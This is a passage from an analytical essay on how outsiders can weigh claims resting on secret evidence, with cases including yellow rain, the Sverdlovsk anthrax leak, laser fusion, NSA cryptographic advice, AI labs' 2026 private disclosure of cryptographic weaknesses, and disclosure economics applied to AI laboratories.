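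The interviews were unreliable too. In 1979, interpreters for an Army team picked only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. From 1983 to 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments checked such stories more carefully. One man who had described watching an attack "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about it from others. A resistance leader had never seen an attack, though he had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened.

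In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information about the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government did not publish this, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it only from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) point out in *Yellow Rain* that the administration repeated the charge in 1985.

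The completeness premise failed badly, because the secret files that officials asked the public to trust contained some of the best evidence against the officials' claim. People with clearances had found many of the errors, including the pollen and the failed toxin tests, but they could not make the government correct what it had said.

Katz and Singer disagree with Meselson's conclusion. After studying 8,529 declassified pages, they argue that the evidence strongly suggests that chemical or biological weapons were used, though it does not settle the matter. Over 60% of the refugees' reports of attacks between 1979 and 1982 were consistent with other intelligence, such as known battles and flights. Some of the samples that had tested positive contained no pollen, and bees couldn't explain similar reports from Afghanistan.

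The reports' match with battles and flights is weaker evidence than it sounds. Aircraft often attacked Hmong areas, so many reports would match a flight even if no aircraft carried poison. Nobody recovered a contaminated shell or rocket. Tucker notes that the future CIA director Robert Gates told the Senate in 1991 that the claim about Afghanistan had been false. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots very well, but that doesn't rule out every other chemical, and Meselson and Robinson themselves allow for tear gas and similar agents.

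### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials said spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which would suggest a banned weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed infected meat.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe the American evidence, which included signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, the Soviet defence minister's visit to the city, and second-hand reports from Soviet doctors.

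Meselson was in effect a cleared reviewer in this dispute, because the CIA invited him to its headquarters in 1980 to look at the evidence. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, he believes he saw everything the CIA's main analyst on the case had seen.

Meselson was not convinced by the analysts' account of the leak. People had kept dying for nearly two months, although experts thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days. The analysts therefore supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the leak. But the intelligence contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and Meselson thought this cast doubt on the sources. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk had also noticed nothing unusual.

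In 1986 Meselson met Soviet doctors who had treated the Sverdlovsk victims, and in 1988 some of them came to the United States, where they described 96 cases and 64 deaths and showed photographs of damaged intestines. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson judged their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. He called for further study and noted that the American evidence was still largely classified. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

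Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said publicly in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. The following month Meselson led a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used gravestones, pathologists' notes, a government list of the dead and interviews with families.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes that began there on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses,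 the wind blew along that line only on 2 April.

*New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already reported that the victims inhaled the spores, and autopsies confirmed it. The American analysts had been right about the leak, but they did not need infected meat to explain the later deaths, because some people had fallen ill as much as six weeks after inhaling the spores. Meselson and colleagues still disagreed with American experts about the size of the release. They estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, an amount that defensive research might have involved, while the American experts thought it must have been pounds.

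### What separated the two cases

The 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told readers to disregard claims that secret intelligence proved the yellow rain charge. That rule worked well for yellow rain, but it would have led readers to ignore a correct conclusion about Sverdlovsk.

Some seemingly useful clues would not have distinguished the two cases. The Soviet Union kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk, and Laos and Vietnam kept out the United Nations team investigating yellow rain. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners anyway, and before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power the Soviet government did not release even ordinary health statistics. American officials also adjusted both stories to fit awkward facts, adding pollen to their account of yellow rain and infected meat to their account of Sverdlovsk.

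A better clue was how the evidence held up when people outside the US government could check part of it. By the mid-1980s independent scientists had examined the yellow spots and found a natural explanation, and friendly governments' laboratories had failed to find the toxin. Nobody had similar samples from Sverdlovsk, so the American claim about it had not been tested in this way.

The location of the outbreak was also evidence for a leak. Both governments agreed that anthrax had infected people in Sverdlovsk, and American newspapers had named the city as a suspected biological weapons site before 1979. Animal anthrax was common in the region, which made the meat story believable, but it was also common in several other regions. Suppose that a large outbreak from bad meat was equally likely in any of ten regions, two of which had suspect laboratories. A leak could have happened only in those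 two, so the location alone would favour a leak by 5 to 1.

The Soviet doctors' own figures contained another hint that meat was not the source. Families usually share their meat, yet all but one of the patients were adults, and about two-thirds of them were men. Exposure at work explains this pattern better, but only in part, since Meselson and colleagues could not explain why none of the inhalation victims they found was under 24.

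The yellow rain affair may have misled people about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think it probably strengthened Meselson's doubts, since the same agencies had made both claims. It is reasonable to trust a source less after it has been wrong, but the two claims relied on quite different evidence. The yellow rain claim relied on refugees who had misidentified bee droppings, and their mistake did not make the satellite pictures of roadblocks used to support the Sverdlovsk claim less reliable.

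In 1988 a careful outsider could have thought that yellow rain was unlikely to be a weapon and that a leak at Sverdlovsk was more likely than not, though the second judgement was much less certain. Meselson was wrong about Sverdlovsk for several years even though he had seen the secret evidence, but he kept asking to visit the city and published the proof against his earlier view.

### Laser fusion and the Halite-Centurion tests

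Officials have also cited secret experiments as evidence that a technology would work. In the main American approach to laser fusion, a laser heats the inside of a small metal can, filling it with X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. The aim is *ignition*, the point at which fusion heats the fuel enough to keep the reaction spreading. *Gain* is the energy the fusion releases divided by the energy the laser delivers.

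From the late 1970s to 1988, Livermore and Los Alamos ran secret tests called Halite-Centurion, in which X-rays from underground nuclear explosions crushed the capsules instead. William Broad described the work in The New York Times in March 1988 and reported that scientists disagreed about what it implied. The official public summary was only a few lines in a 1995 review of the field by John Lindl, a leading Livermore physicist. Lindl wrote that the tests, run at energies greater than laboratories could supply, had settled the fundamental questions about whether high gain was feasible.

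In 1990 a National Academy of Sciences committee whose members could see classified results recommended trying for ignition with a laser of one to two megajoules. The committee could publish its advice and general reasons, but not the energies used in underground tests or the capsule designs, so researchers without clearance couldn't work out how much margin the proposed laser would have.

The bomb tests showed that a capsule could burn if driven hard enough, but they left open whether a two-megajoule laser would be enough. A careful reader could notice this gap even from the short public summary. A bomb supplies abundant X-rays directly, but a laser has to produce them inside the can, where hot gas can scatter the beams and the capsule may be crushed unevenly.

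Suppose an outsider thought there was a 60% chance that the capsules would work when driven hard enough and, if so, a 50% chance that the laser could drive them. The outsider would then put the chance of ignition at 30%. Complete trust in the secret result would raise the first figure to 100%, but the chance of ignition only to 50%. Ignoring the tests would therefore leave the estimate 20 points too low, while becoming nearly certain after hearing "feasibility is settled" would make it far too high.

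The laser, called the National Ignition Facility, opened at Livermore in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion. Its managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012 but did not. The best shots released less than 1% as much fusion energy as the laser had delivered, considerably less than computer simulations had predicted. In 2013 an Academy panel with access to secret material judged ignition unlikely within the next several years, citing gaps between the simulations and the experiments.

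On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. Livermore's scientists achieved this by improving the capsules and the metal can, and by using somewhat more laser energy. The result showed that the critics who thought a laser of this size would never ignite a capsule were wrong, although those who believed it could had been overconfident about when.

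Secrecy did hold back discussion of the approach. Until the Department of Energy declassified much of the subject in December 1993, American scientists could not openly discuss ideas that Japanese and German researchers were already publishing. Afterwards, critics could debate the design in public. Stephen Bodner, who had led the Naval Research Laboratory's laser fusion programme, argued that it would probably not ignite.

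Secrecy is harder to blame for the missed goal in 2012. The problems arose largely in the parts of the design that the bombs had bypassed, and the scientists published their disappointing results. The public record also gave good reason to doubt the schedule. In the early 1970s, Livermore physicists had suggested that a laser of about one kilojoule might be enough to break even, but by the end of the 1980s their Nova laser was firing tens of kilojoules without achieving ignition.

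Outsiders still cannot tell whether the secret results should have made the planners more cautious. If the capsules ignited underground with more energy than they needed, the planners had some reason for optimism. But if the capsules needed far more energy than the new laser could provide, the results were a warning, even though officials had told the public they were reassuring.

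## Cryptography: trusting people who know of weaknesses they will not describe

Most cryptographers publish their work, but some of the most capable codebreakers do not. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and that outsiders have no idea what they have achieved since the Second World War. The agency both protects American communications and reads other countries'. When it gives advice about ciphers without explaining why, cryptographers have to guess which of these purposes the advice serves.

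### The unexplained tables in DES

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher that banks and other businesses could use, and IBM submitted one. It became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. By then IBM had consulted the NSA, and the design had changed. The key, the secret number that unlocks a message, was shorter, and the eight tables that scramble the data were different. Neither IBM nor the NSA would publish the rules for choosing the tables.

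Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and their colleagues at Stanford objected to both changes. They argued that a rich organisation could build a machine to try every key. They also found regularities in the tables and suspected that the NSA had planted a *trapdoor*, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use.

In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee, which was cleared to see the classified evidence, reported that the NSA had not tampered with the design of the Data Encryption Standard. It also reported that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was long enough and had helped indirectly with the substitution tables. Critics could not check these findings, and suspicion of the tables lasted for another decade.

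In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack. It worked well against several other ciphers but surprisingly badly against DES, and even small changes to the tables could make DES weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its rules for choosing the tables secret because publishing them would have revealed the method and lost the United States an advantage over other countries.

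It is still unclear who deserves credit for the tables. Coppersmith described them as IBM's work, but according to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped strengthen them. Either way, the secret reason was a good one, and the Senate committee had been right.

But the critics were right about the key. According to the same NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM started from 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so going from 64 to 56 made a search 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in under three days. Neither complete trust nor complete distrust of the NSA would have led to the right conclusion about both the key and the tables. But nobody needed to trust the NSA about the key, because anyone could count the possible keys.

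### Dual EC and the curve seeds

In 2006 the standards bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved a random number generator known as Dual EC. Ciphers need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The generator used constants that the NSA had supplied. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST had asked a colleague on the drafting group where one of these constants came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public.

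Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the constants in Dual EC could have kept a secret that made the generator's output predictable. They could not show that anyone had done so, and NIST left the generator in its standard. In 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about a programme to weaken commercial encryption, and linked it to Dual EC. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowing of any flaw. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. An expert panel that reviewed the affair for NIST recommended that the agency take the NSA's advice only when it could assess that advice and reject it if necessary.

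The scandal also made people suspicious of a harmless set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Elliptic curve cryptography makes keys from points on a mathematical curve, and the NIST set includes P-256, which protects much of the internet, and the larger P-384. The NSA had supplied the "seeds", the starting numbers used to generate the curves. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) recounts that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA in 2014 where the seeds came from. Solinas said he had made them from a humorous English message but could no longer remember the message or exactly what he had done with it.

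Solinas's explanation was nearly true, though it sounds like a poor excuse. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic worked out how he had made the seeds and claimed a bounty that another cryptographer, Filippo Valsorda, had offered three years earlier. Solinas had acted in good faith, though part of the recipe was a date and not the phrase he remembered. By then, Cook writes, suspicion had held back adoption of the curves for years.

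### The advice of 2015

In August 2015 the NSA told its suppliers to prepare for *post-quantum cryptography*, meaning ciphers that should withstand a future quantum computer. It advised those who had not yet moved to elliptic curves, which it had promoted for years, not to spend much on doing so now. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, describes oddities in the accompanying list of approved algorithms. The list dropped the elliptic curve P-256 but kept another, P-384. It also restored RSA, an older system that the agency had been phasing out, in a version roughly as strong as P-256.

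Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes weighed the rival explanations that autumn in their paper *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. One was that the NSA meant what it had written about quantum computers. This explains the general advice better than it explains RSA's return, because a quantum computer would break RSA too. The agency may have expected RSA to last somewhat longer than elliptic curve cryptography, since breaking it should take a bigger quantum computer.

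Another was that the NSA could break elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes thought it very unlikely that the agency had planted weak curves in the 1990s. They argued that, with the computers of the time, it could have found a weak curve by trying seeds only if an enormous family of curves was weak, and that other mathematicians would probably have noticed such a family by 2015. The discovery about the seeds has since supported their view. Their argument applies much less to the possibility that the NSA later found a weakness affecting all curves of a certain size.

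Koblitz and Menezes also discussed whether the NSA could break the post-quantum replacements, or wanted Russia and China to waste effort on them. They took seriously the more mundane possibility that its motive was political, because the NSA had given its usual contractors no advance notice and NIST's staff were surprised. After Dual EC, nobody would trust what the NSA said about elliptic curves, so it may have wanted to leave the subject and start again.

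The political explanation accounts for the haste but not for why the agency dropped only P-256. The agency may have wanted to simplify its list of algorithms, since it had already required P-384 for Top Secret material and now wanted one list for everything. But then it should also have asked for a stronger version of RSA. Koblitz and Menezes did not settle on an explanation.

### What to expect from the next unexplained claim

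Cryptographers suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the DES tables, the curve seeds and Dual EC. All three cases are now settled, and the NSA had done so in one. Someone who began by treating every rate of sabotage as equally likely should now put the chance of sabotage in the next such case at 40%, but the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 75%. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out any sabotage that nobody has discovered.

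Three cases are too few to settle the prior, but their details are more useful than the count. The NSA refused to explain itself over both the DES tables and Dual EC, so the refusal alone is almost worthless as a clue. The cases differed in whether the NSA could have given a harmless explanation. Explaining the rules for the DES tables would have revealed a method of attack. Using an openly generated constant for Dual EC would have removed the suspicion without revealing anything, but the NSA rejected that option. An outsider should therefore be more suspicious when someone with secret evidence turns down a harmless way to reassure people.

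The NSA can benefit from a trapdoor only if people adopt the system that contains it. But in 2015 it told people to stop investing in elliptic curves, so if it could break them, it would eventually lose access as people followed its advice. The advice would be a trick only if the NSA could break the replacements, which is harder to arrange when researchers around the world design them in a public competition, as they did for NIST's current post-quantum standards.

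### Rumours and a review group

Before Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and a shortened AES in July 2026, it sent the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers and gave the US government advance copies. The company also asked what researchers should do if an AI model found a flaw that put real systems at risk, but did not answer the question. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that a company that made such a discovery might be "sworn to secrecy".

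By late November rumours were spreading quickly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic had privately shown new results to several cryptographers that month, and that on 26 November Nature speculated about a devastating breakthrough. According to some rumours, AI could now factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. Others concerned P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

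That weekend a website appeared for the new Cryptography Incident Review Group. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, describes its 21 members as researchers from universities, institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, serving in a personal capacity. They planned to assess new attacks and advise on disclosure. The site listed one statement as "forthcoming". Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, had posted about the group online, and then had to explain that it was independent and that his post was not a hint. Knodel finds it ironic that a group formed to give calm advice had fed the speculation.

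It was reasonable to treat the group's appearance as some evidence of a new result, because experts are more likely to organise when they have something to review. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, reasoned carefully from public information in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, published on 30 November, where he complained that he had "no inside knowledge" (Schneier, 2026). The members' names suggested a result about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over an open line. He thought the newer systems based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, were easier targets than RSA, with elliptic curves in between. He also warned that a result can astonish cryptographers without letting anyone read real messages.

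The same day, Anthropic published results on lattices, including a theoretical quantum attack on problems related to the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group then issued a statement in which it concluded that the attack would need more computation than attacks already known against those standards, and recommended continuing the move to them. Other cryptographers could check this assessment against the published papers.

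The lattice papers seemed to account for the rumours, but they did not rule out other secrets. It was still easy to conclude that there was nothing else to find. In an article published three days later, Knodel treated the episode as a false alarm and wrote that "we are largely fine". On 30 November The Information also reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), which quotes the report, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

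### Warnings without details

On 2 December the NSA told operators of America's most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US offices added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Nobody named any affected algorithm. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, endorsed the government's call.

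Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, was less measured. In posts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he wrote that "we were briefed on something", called it a big deal, and told readers to assume that it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, as Shostack notes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

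Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), would not name the affected algorithms either, but he told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and was unrelated to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, also published a statement that day. Soghoian points out that the statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards but did not seem to address the private disclosures.

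Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses. Besides the assurances already described, the companies promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. That promise is better evidence than another assurance because it is expensive to keep and outsiders can check much of it. Anyone who connects to a website can see which kind of encryption it offers.

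The next day Reuters reported that the research itself had largely stopped. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and let the NSA see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

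### Reading the official advice for clues

Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic software of the Go programming language, published the most influential analysis, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, within hours of the NSA's warning. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He had no inside information and based this conclusion on the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for.

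The NSA's list of things to check included elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521, which covers P-256 without naming it. The list did not include RSA. The NSA suggested RSA or P-384 as a temporary substitute where operators could not yet use post-quantum signatures. It also accepted "hybrid" encryption, which combines an old method with a new one. It had previously discouraged this, and Valsorda took the change as a sign of haste. He also inferred that exploiting the weakness did not require a quantum computer, because the news had come from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in building one.

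Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, was more cautious. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so it can leave out a good one. P-256 had been missing from the approved list since 2015. An official who told operators to follow the old list would have flagged P-256 whether or not anyone had just found a weakness in it, so the omission alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

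The advice about RSA is more informative, because the NSA would hardly send its own contractors to RSA if it had just learned that RSA was weak. This counts against Prince's first post, although Prince had been briefed and Valsorda had not. Prince may have spoken broadly to avoid identifying the real problem. Wang also notes that Google's Chrome browser is dropping website certificates that use P-256 but not those that use P-384 or RSA. Google has some reason to know more than it can say, and it would not disrupt websites without a reason. Together, the clues make a weakness in 256-bit curves more likely than not, but they give little indication of how serious it is.

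Readers with less expertise drew wilder conclusions from the same announcement. In *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, orthonormal (2026) called the announcement fairly strong evidence that AI had found an efficient way, at least in theory, to factor numbers or break elliptic curves. A commenter suggested that an intelligence agency might be about to build a working quantum computer.

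Wang argued that the NSA had known about the weakness since 2015. That would explain why the agency dropped P-256, kept P-384 and discouraged suppliers from moving to elliptic curves. It might also explain why the agency opposed hybrids, since there would be little point in adding a method it knew to be weak. According to Wang, Menezes now suspects something similar.

This would solve the riddle neatly, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. Valsorda drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the NSA's opposition to hybrids. Because the agency accepted them as soon as speed mattered, he thought it had probably opposed them only to keep systems simple, as it had always claimed. Wang also asks how the NSA could be sure that P-384 is safe if it had heard of the attack only a few weeks earlier. But if Anthropic paused in October because of the discovery of the attack, the NSA had more than a few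 weeks to study the problem. It also recommended P-384 only as a stopgap. Whitehouse's use of the word "new" is slight evidence against Wang, though the British may know only what the Americans told them.

If Wang is right, the NSA's 2015 advice was a sincere warning with a false explanation, and the agency left most of the public using a weak system for eleven years. That would be a fairly good reason to act on the NSA's warnings while doubting its reassurances.

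### How many people have confirmed it?

By 5 December three US offices, eight companies and the NCSC had publicly supported the claim or the advice based on it, but most of these twelve organisations had learned about the discoveries from one another.

| Who | How they knew |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own researchers found weaknesses |
| NSA and two other US offices | The companies told the government |
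| NCSC | The Americans told it |
| Prince | Somebody briefed Cloudflare |
| Valsorda | He read the NSA's advice |
| Schneier's source | Unknown |

If each independent confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who started at even odds and treated all twelve organisations as independent would multiply by 3 twelve times and put the odds above 500,000 to 1. Only the two companies claim to have found anything themselves, so a more sensible figure is 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. The companies wrote that they had found weaknesses "separately", but they did not say whether they had found the same one. If they had, each would have confirmed the other's result.

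The agencies may still have added something, since the NSA and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, both employ people who could check such a result. When Whitehouse called it "valid", he may have meant that British experts had checked it. That would support the premise that the companies read their evidence correctly. Misreading is a real concern. The AES attack that Anthropic published in July took its AI a week to find, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. But Whitehouse did not explain how he knew, and the NCSC presented its own written advice as a response to the American advisory.

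Double counting matters little to the question of whether a weakness exists, which is very probable either way, but it matters more to the claim that P-256 is the weak algorithm. On 3 December Schneier published *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), in which he was surprised that the NSA would hurry people towards such new algorithms. Soghoian reports that Schneier later added a note that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Cryptographers often call a cipher broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be.

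Schneier's judgement of his source deserves some weight. But he had previously given reasons that anyone could examine, and now he was passing on a conclusion. His readers can't tell whether the source had seen the findings or had read Valsorda's post the day before. By 4 December int08h described a "consensus" that P-256 was weaker than people had thought, but admitted that it rested on hints and second-hand reports. Much of that consensus may have come from one man's reading of a single document.

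Investors reacted too. Constantin (2026), in *Prince: ‘assume anything that uses RSA’ after NSA encryption guidance*, reported that Bitcoin, whose owners prove ownership with a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell to a two-year low. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, add that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. The fall in Bitcoin's price would be separate evidence of a weakness only if some sellers knew more than the public. Most had probably read the same announcements as everyone else, and some were reacting to the fall itself.

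The people best placed to correct these impressions said little. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are bound to silence, and those who spoke out could lose access to the most important event in their field. This makes their silence hard to interpret, because a cryptographer who says nothing may know nothing or may know exactly what is wrong. If leading cryptographers were free to talk, their failure to endorse Valsorda's theory would count against it. People without inside knowledge can speak freely, so they supply most of what the public hears.

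### Acting on the warning

An outsider can act without settling most of this. Quantum computers had already given organisations a reason to replace both RSA and elliptic curves, and the replacement is the same whichever of them is weak. The hidden findings do affect how fast to move and what to replace first.

Spies are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so people who ignored a true warning would expose everything they sent in the meantime. But Soghoian fears that an unplanned rush will take important systems offline and cost far more than an orderly change. A moderate response would be to move secret communications first, since the software for that already exists, and to test changes to other systems before making them.

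A hybrid also reduces how much anyone has to trust the NSA, because an attacker has to break both the elliptic curve and ML-KEM to read a message. Someone who suspects the agency of steering people towards encryption it can break can therefore follow its warning and lose almost nothing if the suspicion is right, since the elliptic curve still protects their messages as well as it did before.

### Withholding a result and stopping the research

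The case for withholding the methods is strong. New algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to spread through the world's computer systems, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers. If the companies published a working method now, attackers could use it immediately, and most defenders could not respond for years. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and the companies at least told people what to do in the meantime.

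The case for hiding the name of the algorithm is weaker. The NSA could not give useful advice without hinting at the problem, and Valsorda needed only a few hours to reach a plausible guess. A foreign intelligence service could have done the same. The secrecy probably confused system administrators, who had to work out what to replace first, more than it misled capable attackers. Withholding official confirmation still has some value, because it leaves attackers unsure whether they are wasting their time.

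Secrecy also helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The method IBM knew about in 1974 stayed out of the open literature for 16 years. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are about 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic made its discovery around October, when its pause began, a rival could make the same discovery by January 2027, months before even Anthropic and OpenAI finish protecting themselves. This is a rough guess, because the companies have not given dates and a model's general ability doesn't determine when it will find a particular flaw.

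Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, used this point in an essay in Fortune on 4 December. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing research down, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If other countries continue the work, a pause in America keeps defenders from learning about the next weakness but doesn't stop attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. Both companies have an interest in continuing their research, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

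Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. Code-breaking is a matter of national security, and a company that finds a serious weakness creates something spies would like to steal. A temporary pause would give officials time to arrange safer handling. Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the agency's proposals could also stop foreign cryptographers at American companies from seeing their own work once the government had classified it.

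The restrictions would affect outsiders' beliefs even about sound algorithms. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and nobody has reported success. Suppose researchers would find and publish an attack on 80% of weak ciphers. The absence of a published attack would then favour a cipher being strong by 5 to 1. If the NSA saw every finding first and suppressed three-quarters of them, researchers would publish attacks on only 20% of weak ciphers, and the absence of one would favour strength by only 1.25 to 1.

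The government could limit that damage by letting independent cryptographers review and report on what it suppresses, as it did in 1993 with the secret cipher Skipjack. The companies might also be able to prove that they have an attack without revealing it, much as Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support an earlier claim about breaking elliptic curves with a quantum computer. The joint statement of 5 December included no such proof, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group has published no assessment of the withheld findings.

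## Closed AI laboratories: what outsiders can infer from selective release

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of their cryptography findings but announced that the findings existed. AI laboratories don't usually mention results they decide not to publish, so outsiders have to interpret the published results without knowing what is missing, and work out whether a laboratory's silence on a subject means anything.

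### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have studied a similar question about sellers and buyers. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove their products' quality will do so, because buyers will think badly of those who don't. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains this argument, known as *unravelling*. The firm with the best news discloses it first, which makes silence look worse, so the firm with the next best news discloses too, and so on.

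Suppose 90 AI laboratories have each tested a model on the same research tasks. The scores are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and 15 laboratories got each score. Outsiders know that every laboratory has a score, but not what the score is. Each laboratory wants outsiders to think highly of its model, and can either publish its real score or keep quiet.

If all the laboratories kept quiet, outsiders would assume that each had the average score, 50%. Those with 60% or more would therefore gain by publishing. Once they have, the silent ones must have 0%, 20% or 40%, an average of 20%, so those with 40% publish too. The average for the rest is now 10%, so those with 20% publish. Only the laboratories with 0% are still silent, and everyone can work out their score.

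Real audiences are less suspicious than this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had people play a version of this game for money. Players who received no report overestimated the hidden number.

The argument also requires scores that nobody can fake. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes that firms in these models disclose only true information, as they might if an auditor could catch a lie. If laboratories could claim any score, those that scored 20% would claim 80%, and outsiders would learn little from claims or silence. Unravelling therefore works much better when outsiders can check the evidence than when they see only conclusions drawn from hidden evidence.

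Publishing must also do little harm to a laboratory. If it gave away trade secrets that mattered as much to a laboratory as 15 points of reputation, the laboratories with 20% would stay silent too.

### When a laboratory has nothing to report, or may not report it

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if outsiders aren't sure whether a firm has any news. Suppose 30 of the 90 laboratories never ran the test, though their models would have scored 50% on average, and the other 60 are spread evenly over the six scores. After the laboratories with 40% or more have published, the silent laboratories are these 30 and the 20 that scored 0% or 20%. Their average is 34%, so a laboratory with 20% does better by staying silent and letting outsiders think it may not have run the test.

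A ban on publishing has a similar effect. Suppose a rule, such as a classification order, also bars half of the tested laboratories from publishing, whatever their scores, and outsiders can't tell which laboratories it covers.

| What outsiders know | Who stays silent | Outsiders' estimate for a silent laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory has a score and may publish it | Those with 0% | 0% |
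| A third have no score | Those without a score, and those with 0% or 20% | 34% |
| A third have no score, and a rule silences half of the rest | Those two groups, and free laboratories with 0%, 20% or 40% | 44% |

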